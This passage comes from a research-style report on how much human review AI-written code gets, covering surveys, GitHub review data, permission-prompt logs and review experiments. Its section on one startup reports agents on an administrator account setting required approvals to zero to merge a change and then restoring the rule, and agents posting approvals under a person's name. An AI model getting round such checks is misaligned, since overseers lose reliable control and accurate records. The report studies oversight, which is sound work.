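They also ranked their review activities by how much time they spent on each. For human-authored requests, working out the intent from the description ranked first on average. For AI-authored requests, it ranked below reasoning about the logic, testing risky behaviour and looking at the surrounding code, while running the program moved up. This shift makes sense if AI-written descriptions are unreliable, but it could lead reviewers to miss a fault like the invoice page's, which they can notice only by knowing what the page was meant to do.

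For the questions about doubt, reviewers considered a part of a change that was probably fine but that they couldn't verify in time. Refusing approval was the most common response for AI-authored code, at 43.9%, compared with 19.4% for human-authored code. Others would ask for evidence or for another reviewer, which also delays approval. Counting all three responses, 89% would hold back an AI-authored change and 75% a human-authored one. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the 24.5-point gap in refusals alone, which suggests that reviewers are strict with both kinds of code when they have doubts.

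A reviewer has to feel some doubt before any of these answers applies, and code like the invoice page may not raise any.

These stated standards also don't match every experiment. In the Microsoft experiment described earlier, engineers rated the same code no lower when its description mentioned AI. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject changes labelled as written by a person or an AI, and the label made no detectable difference. The stated standards and the experiments could both be right, because a label on a short piece of code is a much weaker signal than a large pull request from a stranger who can't explain it. But reviewers may also be less strict with AI-written code than they think.

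### Who lets agents run unattended?

In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll of 1,100 people, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run "entirely on autopilot". Stack Overflow didn't publish the exact question, so it's unclear whether the result includes the 41% of respondents who didn't use agents. If it does, many of those who answered "never" had no agent to supervise. Otherwise, the result means that most agent users supervise their agents at least some of the time.

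"Autopilot" could also mean several things. A developer might let an agent edit files and run commands for an hour, then read every changed line before opening a pull request. Another might approve each command but never read the resulting code. The first developer may know far more about the finished code, even though the agent ran unattended.

The same poll found that 60% block agents from making system changes without approval. This is closer to describing a setting, which people can report more reliably than how carefully they read code. But it doesn't show what happens when an agent asks for approval, and Claude Code users approve nearly every request. The April answers may also be out of date, because Anthropic switched to automatic approval in August.

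Developers seem somewhat less worried about agents than they were. In the 2025 survey, 57% strongly agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy, and 56% about security and privacy. In April 2026, 47% had strong concerns about accuracy and 44% about security and privacy, though these were still the two biggest concerns. Part of the fall may come from a change in who answered, because nearly twice the share of respondents used agents by then, and people who find a tool too risky are less likely to use it.

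Stack Overflow's 2025 question about vibe coding shows how much a word can affect survey answers. The company defined vibe coding as generating software from prompts, which many people who use agents do every day. Yet 77% said it wasn't part of their professional work, and only about 15% said it was. In the same survey, 31% said they used agents at work, mostly for software development. Many people probably answered based on the term's association with accepting code unread. Those who said no may in fact read the code before accepting it, or they may have disliked the label.

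### How far to believe the answers

People choose whether to answer surveys, and Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey. These visitors may be people who still look things up and compare answers rather than just asking a chatbot. Rahman and colleagues gathered public email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn. They got 239 responses, so at most about 6% of the people on the email list replied. Reviewers with strong feelings about AI-written code had more reason to reply.

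Long surveys lose respondents, and Stack Overflow's *the 2026 developer survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) acknowledged that the survey was long. It had 103 questions, up from 62 the year before. Fewer than half of the 30,903 respondents answered the question about trust, compared with about two thirds in 2025. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI, whether they liked it or not. With 14,304 answers, random error is under one percentage point, but the sample's size doesn't correct for bias in who answered.

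The format of a question can also push people towards an answer. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which would inflate the share who say they always check. To avoid this, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to choose between specific actions. But they also put human and AI authorship side by side, which could prompt reviewers to look for a difference. They also asked what makes approving AI-authored changes *more* difficult, although about 30% of those who answered didn't describe them as harder.

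Respondents may also want to look careful. Programmers know they are supposed to read code before submitting it, and many projects and employers hold them responsible for every line, so few people like to admit, even anonymously, that they skip this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues described earlier, most of those who said they carefully reviewed the code also said they often approved some kinds of agent action without looking closely.

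People can misjudge their own work even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. The developers in METR's early 2025 experiment thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Similarly, a developer who remembers the three changes they read closely last week but forgets the twenty they skimmed could sincerely report that they always check.

Both tendencies mostly push in the same direction, so answers that make the respondent look worse deserve more weight. The share of developers who always check before committing is probably below Sonar's 48%, and the share of teams that have become less rigorous about code quality is probably above 12%. Answers about trust are harder to correct, because scepticism about AI may impress some colleagues, while an employer that sets targets for AI use may prefer enthusiasm.

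## How much human review does AI-written code actually get?

Surveys only measure what developers say about their checking. GitHub keeps a history of every public pull request, including its comments, approvals and merge time, so researchers can count reviews without relying on anyone's memory. But when a maintainer merges a change without commenting, the history doesn't show how much of it they read, if any.

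### Three in five with no recorded review

Duma and colleagues looked at 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users star a project to bookmark it). They found no recorded review on 20,621 (61%). AI agents were the only reviewers of another 7,625. A person took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (about 16%), but only 1,316 of those were reviewed without AI.

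The requests come from a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan describe in *AIDev* (2026). According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), they date from December 2024 to July 2025, and OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of them, while Claude Code wrote only 459. So although the study came out in May 2026, its 61% mostly describes how people handled Codex in its first few months.

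The result also depends on what counts as a review. Duma and colleagues treated a request without comments as unreviewed, though they note that someone may have approved it silently. Their study also seems to have left out formal verdicts (such as an approval or a request for changes) and comments on particular lines of code. Its total of 39,122 comments exactly matches the number of general discussion comments in the dataset, and Li and colleagues list the other two categories separately.

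Including them would barely change the 61%. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 39.7% of the same requests had at least one formal review or comment from an account other than the author's, which leaves 60% with neither. The 16% is less certain. It may be too low, because Russo found a formal review on 24.2% of the requests, and some of these may be approvals from people who wrote no comment. Some requests may also be wrongly counted in the 16%. A pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of whoever started the agent, so a developer who comments on their own agent's request could count as its human reviewer.

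Russo found that 57.7% of the accepted pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among those with no review or comment, 80% were merged that quickly, while those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Six minutes is very little time to read a large change, but a developer who works with an agent can read the code before opening the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that self-review.

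### The same projects, with and without agents

These figures might suggest that developers read each other's code and wave agents' code through. To check, Duma and colleagues compared agent-authored and human-authored requests within the same repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). This table shows the results as shares of all requests, including those that nobody reviewed:

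| Recorded review | All agent-authored (33,596) | Agent-authored, shared repositories (9,616) | Human-authored, same repositories (5,574) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Any person** | **15.9%** | **30.1%** | **30.8%** |

In the same repositories, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-authored requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 31% of human-authored ones (1,718 of 5,574). Agent-authored requests were slightly more likely to get some kind of review.

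Human involvement rises from 16% to 30% between the first two columns because the comparison within shared repositories leaves out smaller projects. According to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the human-authored requests in the dataset come from 818 repositories with at least 500 stars. Of the 23,980 agent-authored requests outside the comparison, only 10% had any recorded human involvement, and 74% had no recorded review. A popular project is more likely to have several maintainers and a rule about approvals. A project with one active developer may have nobody else to review the code.

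Russo reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model that separates differences between repositories from differences between requests in the same repository. About 78% of the variation in whether an agent-authored request drew any review or comment was between repositories, even after adjusting for the size of the change, the agent that wrote it and the popularity of the project. The 61% average would therefore be different for a different mix of projects.

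In these popular projects, about seven in ten pull requests written by people also had no comment from another person, so a lack of recorded human attention isn't unique to agents' code.

The label "human-authored" needs caution, however. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 requests with that label, about one in six, after finding that bots or AI agents had written them. Many of the rest may contain code that a person accepted from an assistant. The comparison is therefore between requests that came openly from an agent and those that didn't.

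In repositories with at least ten agent-authored and ten human-authored requests, Russo found that 9.6% of the agent-authored requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human-authored ones. Project owners or members had launched 44% of the agent-authored requests but had written 28% of the human-authored ones, so many of the quick merges may be maintainers accepting work they had asked for themselves.

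Quick merges without review may have become less common since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked public repositories that receive agent-authored pull requests. The share of those requests merged with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, while the share for human-authored requests stayed at about 14%. The fall makes the 61% a poor guide to 2026, but AI reviewers could account for some of it. The researchers also identified agents by their accounts, so they may have counted agents' work as human-authored when it was submitted from developers' own accounts.

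### When a comment is an order

The two kinds of request differ more in who reviews them. Among reviewed requests, people alone reviewed 25% of the human-authored ones but only 8% of the agent-authored ones. Mixed reviews, by both people and AI agents, were more common for agent-authored requests, at 34% compared with 22%. In a mixed review, a person may read the whole change independently or only respond to the problems the AI reviewer listed.

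People also commented differently on agent-authored requests, where 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, compared with fewer than 2% on human-authored requests in the same repositories. Duma and colleagues classified the comments by searching for set patterns, such as an agent's name together with a verb like "fix" or "update".

An instruction to an agent, or steering comment, is weak evidence that a person evaluated the code. A developer who sees a test fail on the invoice page can write "fix the failing test" without opening the diff. The person steering is also often the one who asked for the work, so the comment may continue the original request rather than offer a second opinion. Some steering does follow careful reading, such as "Only return invoices from the customer's own account," which would have fixed the page. A count of steering comments doesn't show how many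 of them followed a review of the code.

People wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-authored pull request and 0.74 per human-authored one, excluding comments that steer an agent or address automatic tools. Most of the reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they demanded more evidence for AI-authored changes, but any such demands don't show up as more comments. Part of the gap may be politeness, since the count includes "thanks" and people presumably thank agents less often.

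### Longer conversations, fewer questions

Comments on particular lines of code show in more detail how reviewers engage with a change. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 conversations made up of such comments from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. People reviewing code from agents' accounts started 6,519 of them.

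Those conversations were 11.8% longer on average than conversations in which people reviewed human-written code, or roughly 2.0 comments instead of 1.8. The researchers suggest that reviewers may have put in more effort. Much of the extra length could also come from the agents, which joined in after the reviewer's first remarks in two thirds of the conversations. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then explained that it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said this before offering.

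Zhong and colleagues also report that a related change to the code followed 47.6% of conversations about human-written code but only 17.5% of those about agents' code. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 17.5% counts only changes from conversations that ended before the agent replied, and two thirds of the conversations about agents' code went on past that point. Of those that ended there, about half led to a change, close to the rate for human-written code. Changes became less likely as exchanges with agents went on, so long conversations may waste a reviewer's time.

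Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions, which is more worrying for oversight. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% for agents' code. The share of comments that only proposed a change, without a question or any criticism of the code, was 12% for human-written code and 33% for agents' code.

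Perhaps reviewers see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. But asking "why doesn't this check who owns the invoice?" would have exposed the fault on the invoice page, and a reviewer who goes straight to suggesting a better variable name won't ask that.

The study can't show how often reviewers skip agents' code, because it includes only changes that someone commented on. All 300 projects also used AI reviewers heavily, which may affect how people review code in them. Like other studies of public records, it identifies agents by account name, so code that a developer generated with Claude Code and submitted from their own account counts as human-written.

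### Who approved it?

Inside a company, the account name on an approval can also be misleading. Adam Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software using many Claude Code sessions. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the 786 pull requests the company merged between July and October 2026 and linked 657 of them to agents. Unusually, he could compare GitHub's records with saved transcripts of what the agents had done.

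Bashi AI was preparing for a security audit and wanted to show that someone other than the author had approved every change. From 3 October, GitHub enforced that rule for the company's main code. Over the next two weeks, all 263 changes to that code, excluding routine bot updates, had a passing test and an approval from a second account. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by Manji.

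Manji had intended the process to work this way. One agent session reviewed a colleague's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. Sometimes the agent relayed Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded who had made each decision. Manji may have read some of the 71 changes closely and others not at all, and nobody can now find out how many. Of the 71 changes, 57 were also marked as involving an agent. For those changes, one agent had helped write the code and another had submitted the approval, but the record showed two people.

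Of the 391 changes the company merged up to 27 September, 264 had no second approval. At the end of that month, agents also switched off the approval rule to merge particular changes. Once, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. The agents could do this because they were using an administrator's account, which is a strong argument for giving agents their own accounts with fewer permissions.

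The company's two other engineers approved the remaining 192 changes. Manji asked them to rate the statement that they had read and understood every changed line, and one gave it a 3 out of 5 while the other gave it a 4. The engineer who gave it a 3 said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." That engineer also used AI agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post.

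Written reviews can look more thorough than the reading behind them. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight connected pull requests, which together changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, within ten minutes. Each approval came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer may have studied the changes earlier in the day. Anyone counting comments would record eight detailed human reviews, but agents may have drafted all of them.

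A reviewer's request can also go unmet after they approve a change. One engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub doesn't support conditional approvals, so both changes went into the shared code without the fix.

Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One reran a test on their own computer, and it failed in three of five runs although it had passed in the automatic run. The other found it useful to try boundary values, such as the largest allowed amount, but felt that review added little when they read a diff "on its own, like a model would". For the invoice page, the useful check would have been to test with a second customer's account.

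Two engineers at one startup can't represent the industry, and Manji, their manager, was also the person whose approvals were in question. Still, the engineers and Manji had little to gain from these admissions, which makes them easier to believe than a claim to have read everything.

### Supervision while the agent works

Developers can also check an agent while it is still writing code, by approving its actions one at a time or by stopping it partway. The company that makes the agent can log these approvals and interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the tool asked for permission by default.

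People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

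People approved nearly all the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate in August 2026, up from 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also found that, as of June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off completely.

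An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a user who judges every command correctly will still approve 99.9% of them. To measure care, someone has to know which commands the user should have refused.

### Less care, or a different kind?

One explanation for these logs is that people stop paying attention. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, supports this because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. Testers stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% later. Some of that drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click through quickly get there sooner. Even the early figure is low, though. The developer Simon Willison, who wants independent evidence for some of Anthropic's security claims, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real"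 and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't make agents safe.

Anthropic prefers another explanation for its February results, which is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This could be better than constant prompts, because someone who doesn't have to approve every file search has more attention left for the direction of the work. Users also reject plans far more often than prompts, so they don't approve everything by reflex. The most common reason for the interruptions Anthropic analysed was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of them.

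The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt. With prompts off, the user can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17% of interruptions), or because they already had enough help to carry on alone (7%).

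The most experienced users in the data are also unusual. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study compares people at different levels of experience and doesn't track how each person changes.

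Other results fit either explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because there was less to correct. Less reassuringly, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate human involvement. People have good practical reasons not to approve hundreds of steps, but mistakes are also easiest to miss on complex tasks.

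Some of the supervision also depends on the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. That helps when the agent can tell that a request is vague, but an agent asked to let customers download "their invoices" might not notice the ambiguity.

There is fairly strong evidence that people stop reading repeated permission prompts, but only suggestive evidence that they monitor the agent usefully instead. The evidence on monitoring is weaker because the logs record how often users stepped in, but not how often they should have. Researchers could test whether this monitoring works by planting a serious mistake in a long agent run and recording how many experienced users stop the agent in time.

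The automatic classifier is now the default, so many Claude Code users have few prompts to approve. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. People may read these rare prompts more carefully than frequent routine ones, but they may have spent the previous hour working on something else.

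## Do human reviewers catch errors in AI-written code?

GitHub's records show whether somebody reviewed a change, but not whether they noticed its faults. To measure the detection rate, the share of faults that reviewers find, researchers have to know which faults the code contains. This is difficult in everyday work because a fault that every reviewer misses goes unnoticed until something breaks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with short pieces of code. Reviewers also missed faults when people wrote all the code, so any claim that review now fails has to be based on a comparison with what it caught before.

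### What review caught before AI

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examined how teams at Microsoft reviewed code. Developers and managers said the main purpose was to find defects. But of the hundreds of review comments the researchers sorted by topic, only about one in seven concerned a defect, and most of those pointed out small logic errors. Suggestions for cleaner code were more common. Reviews also helped colleagues keep up with each other's work and sometimes produced a better solution.

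A small share of comments about defects doesn't prove that reviewers had a low detection rate, because even a perfect reviewer would have had little to report if the code had few defects. But reviewers were already commenting on variable names in 2013, so a string of such comments on an agent's pull request doesn't show that review has got worse.

Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviewing depends above all on understanding the change. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes comprehension as both the most important skill for reviewers and their greatest challenge. Reviewers at Microsoft could ask the author why a line was there, but the person who submits AI-written code may not know.

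In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) compared defects after release in components of three large open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. Components tended to have more defects if fewer of their changes were reviewed, if reviewers participated less in the discussion, or if reviewers had less expertise in that part of the code. The researchers estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation with up to five.

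These are correlations, and a component that gets little review may be neglected in other ways too. At Sony Mobile, a later team found no relationship between the same measures of coverage and participation and the number of defects, though measures adapted to how the company worked were more closely related to defects. So the evidence that review improved software before AI is decent but not overwhelming. It also suggests that a reviewer's involvement matters at least as much as whether a review took place. If that still holds, a one-word approval of an agent's pull request gives little more protection than no review.

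### Does it help to know that AI wrote the code?

Researchers can test whether disclosure makes reviewers more careful by showing them the same code with and without a label indicating whether a person or an AI wrote it.

For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people three small Java programs containing code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. Most were students, and 20 had never used Copilot. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make 12 mistakes of different kinds. In a zoo management program, for example, it gave lions feathers instead of fur. Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code, and could use Copilot to help. Half of them knew that Copilot had written the code, but the researchers did not tell the other half where it came from.

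Participants who knew that AI had written the code fixed 57.7% of the faults on average, compared with 44.6% for those who didn't. They did better on eight of the 12 faults and worse on one. They also spent about 23% longer looking at particular parts of the code and rated the work as taking more effort. Of the 14 people in the other group, 11 never realised that AI had written the code.

This is the best evidence here that disclosure helps people deal with faults, but it is tentative because the study had so few participants. If the information made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in 24. The researchers also counted repairs rather than detections, so someone who spotted a fault but couldn't fix it got the same score as someone who never saw it. Detection rates may therefore be higher than the repair rates in both groups.

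Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recruited more experienced people. Their 32 participants came from 20 software organisations and had worked in the industry for seven years on average. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so the code itself couldn't explain any difference in how they read it.

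An eye tracker showed that people looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made almost no difference on very simple code. The distance people's eyes jumped between points didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly.

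The first half of that conclusion is sounder than the second. Someone who reads a passage twice, line by line, takes twice as long but makes jumps of the same length, and the second reading could easily turn up a fault the first one missed. The researchers planted faults in the files but deliberately didn't score who found them, so the study can't show whether the extra seconds helped.

The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it. Some compared the code with the prompt to see whether the AI had done what it was asked, while others read the prompt as documentation. Part of the additional time may come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. Prompts could be more useful to reviewers than the label itself. A reviewer of the invoice page who saw the request to let customers download "their invoices"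 might have asked whose invoices the code returned.

Twenty of the 32 participants said they reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 looked for different things, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who distrusted it checked the logic more closely, while those who trusted it expected sound logic and looked for untidy code instead. The only error on the invoice page was in its logic, so a label might have drawn a trusting reviewer's attention away from it.

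### Why the experiments disagree

In the largest experiment, the one by Singh and colleagues mentioned earlier, labels made no detectable difference to the decisions of 385 people. Each participant reviewed a change that included a single proposed revision (*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, 2026). The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex, and took into account whether the revision was correct.

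These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. A person can look at a passage for longer and still reach the same verdict. Tang and colleagues' participants had 20 minutes to act on a suspicion by tracing the code, running it and rewriting it. People deciding whether to accept or reject a single revision have less opportunity to act on a vague suspicion. A label may prompt people to look harder, but this may help only when they have the time and tools to follow up.

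The two studies also used different code. Tang and colleagues used real Copilot output, including mistakes that few people would make. In one program, Copilot had written the expected answers to the sample tests into the code. Knowing that an AI wrote the code gave participants a hint about what kind of mistakes to look for. Khojah and colleagues used files written by people, so believing that an AI wrote them was misleading.

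Students who saw unlabelled code in 2022 or 2023 may also have assumed that a person wrote it. A professional in 2026 might assume that AI was involved regardless of the label, which would shrink the difference between the two conditions.

Chance could also explain the difference. A null result from 385 people deserves more weight than a borderline positive result from 28, although it doesn't rule out a small effect. Rahman and colleagues also summarise a still older experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. However, those students were thinking of an automatic repair tool that predated modern language models. Together, the experiments give projects some reason to ask for disclosure, but not to expect that a label will make reviewers catch many more faults.

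### Accepting code that looks right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The label experiments give no evidence of its simplest form, in which reviewers accept more wrong code when they believe a machine wrote it. If anything, reviewers say they trust AI-authored pull requests less, and Huang and colleagues' students behaved that way too.

Complexity made a clearer difference. Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, with no good evidence that the effect differed between human and AI labels. This is probably because complex code takes more effort to follow, which makes a ready-made suggestion more tempting. If agents produce more complicated changes, reviewers will let more mistakes through even if they trust AI no more than they trust a colleague.

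Tidy code can also mislead people because, like a polished pull request, it is no longer much evidence that somebody took care. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 28 participants praised the readability and style of Copilot's code, and some thought it was better than most people's. Several said the tool was more likely to get the logic wrong than the details. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws partly on studies in which people judged code by its readability, its plausibility or whether it passed tests, rather than by whether it was correct.

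Reviewers also give odd-looking code the benefit of the doubt when they think a person wrote it. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that when a person writes something strangely complex, "there's probably a reason behind it". The developer would find the same code strange if it came from an AI. This is a good argument for disclosing AI use, because it lets reviewers know when not to assume that odd code has a reason behind it. But disclosure helps little with code that looks ordinary, such as the invoice page.

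The label experiments could also miss the kind of automation bias that builds up through habit. A developer who has accepted two hundred good changes from an agent has good reason to expect the next one to be good too, and an hour in a laboratory can't recreate that experience. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands came a little closer because its testers worked through long sessions, but they were approving single actions rather than reviewing code.

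Still, human reviewers do find problems that automatic tests miss. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected AI-written solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real programming problems. The number of rejections doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors, though, because maintainers objected to coding style and violations of project conventions as well as faulty logic.

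### From 77 lines to 56 files

Experimenters choose short pieces of code so that participants can finish in an hour without first learning a large system. Real agent-written changes can be much larger. The eight connected pull requests that an engineer at Bashi AI approved within ten minutes changed 1,325 lines, about 17 times as many as in one of Khojah and colleagues' files.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of the defects in larger changes, but the best-known numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. *Modern Code Review*, a course textbook, says reviewers become much less effective once a change exceeds 200 to 400 lines. One study it cites covered 212,687 pull requests and found that 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in requests of 200 to 400 lines. But larger requests may have contributed few of the detected defects because there were few such requests. To show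 that detection gets worse with size, researchers would also need to know how many defects reviewers missed in requests of each size.

Besides reading a long diff, a reviewer may need to check code outside it. In the experiments, everything a reviewer needed was in a small program or a single file. Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files and gave participants no tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that at a large company, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. An experiment with self-contained files can't measure how often reviewers look beyond the diff, as they would need to for the invoice page.

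Reviewers can also appear more effective in laboratory studies than they are at work. Khojah and colleagues planted several faults in each short file, and Tang and colleagues asked participants to repair the code, so they knew something was broken. At work, many changes contain no serious fault, so a reviewer who finds nothing has little reason to keep looking. People are also unlikely to skim and approve code while their eye movements are being recorded.

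In other ways, reviewing code in a laboratory is harder than reviewing it at work. Professionals reviewing code they know well can draw on years of experience, which the students in Tang and colleagues' study couldn't. Twelve of them had only just finished an introductory Java course. Reviewers now also get help from AI, which 79% of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) used to understand pull requests or guide their review. AI could help reviewers notice that a change affects a distant part of the system, but it could also explain a faulty line so convincingly that they think it's intended.

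The mistakes in AI-written code have changed. Anyone who reads the line can recognise Copilot's lion with feathers as a mistake. The models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes that silly, and those that remain may be harder to see. If so, the repair rates from Tang and colleagues' study could overstate how well people would do now, even though the reviewers are better qualified.

A more informative experiment would plant known faults in changes the size that agents produce, in a project the reviewers know, and compare how often reviewers catch them with how often they catch faults in human-written changes of the same size. It would also need to include changes without planted faults, so that reviewers couldn't assume there was always something to find. Rahman and colleagues propose instead following AI-authored changes after the merge and relating the evidence reviewers had at the time to later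 defects and repairs. This would cover real work, but teams probably review risky changes most carefully, so a simple comparison could make careful review appear to cause defects.

### Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check?

Reviewers need to read unfamiliar code and work out why it fails, and developers have traditionally learned to do this by writing code and getting it wrong. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance interferes with that learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, focused on debugging, reading code and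 understanding concepts.

The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Anthropic describes this as "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. The difference was largest on debugging questions. Using AI saved about two minutes on average, which could easily be due to chance.

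How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six styles:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
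| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than those who worked without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. On these figures, almost the whole gap between people who used AI and people who worked without it comes from those who handed over the coding or debugging to the AI.

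Only two people used the question-asking style linked to the 86% score, so the result doesn't show that anyone could score that high by asking more questions. Participants chose their own styles, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable from the start. People who relied on AI for debugging took the longest, so they may simply have been struggling. The researchers also divided the styles into high-scoring and low-scoring groups after seeing the results, which makes the difference between the groups look larger than it would in a new sample.

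The newsletter Engineer's Codex raised the same objection about the two best scorers. It also objected that the quiz left out writing code, the skill that AI helps with most, and tested skills that the group without AI had practised more. Its third objection was that remembering the contents of a 35-minute tutorial is hardly "skill formation".

The objection about writing code matters little for oversight, because a reviewer has to read and debug code that something else wrote, and the quiz tested roughly those skills. The objection about time is stronger, because a low score a few minutes after a task doesn't show that a developer's abilities will decline over years of working with AI. The participants were also learning a new library, and someone who already knows Trio might lose nothing by letting an assistant write the code.

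But a quiz taken straight after the task is relevant to review, because many projects let contributors use AI only if they can explain what they submit. In this experiment, participants who had relied heavily on the assistant could answer only about a third of the questions, minutes after finishing working code. They would probably struggle with a reviewer's questions too. Participants used a chat assistant, and an agent that edits the files and runs the program would let people finish while reading even less.

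*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. It compared how different cohorts of learners practise and found a change consistent with AI-assisted practice. Neither differences in skill nor long-standing users taking up AI explain the change. But the comparison can't establish that AI caused it, and the paper relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for causal evidence, so it doesn't independently confirm that AI use harms learning.

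### What experienced engineers fear losing

Anthropic's own engineers had described a similar problem a few months earlier, in August 2025, when the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Anthropic (2025) calls it a "paradox of supervision" because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills if Claude does the coding. One engineer worried more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work without it.

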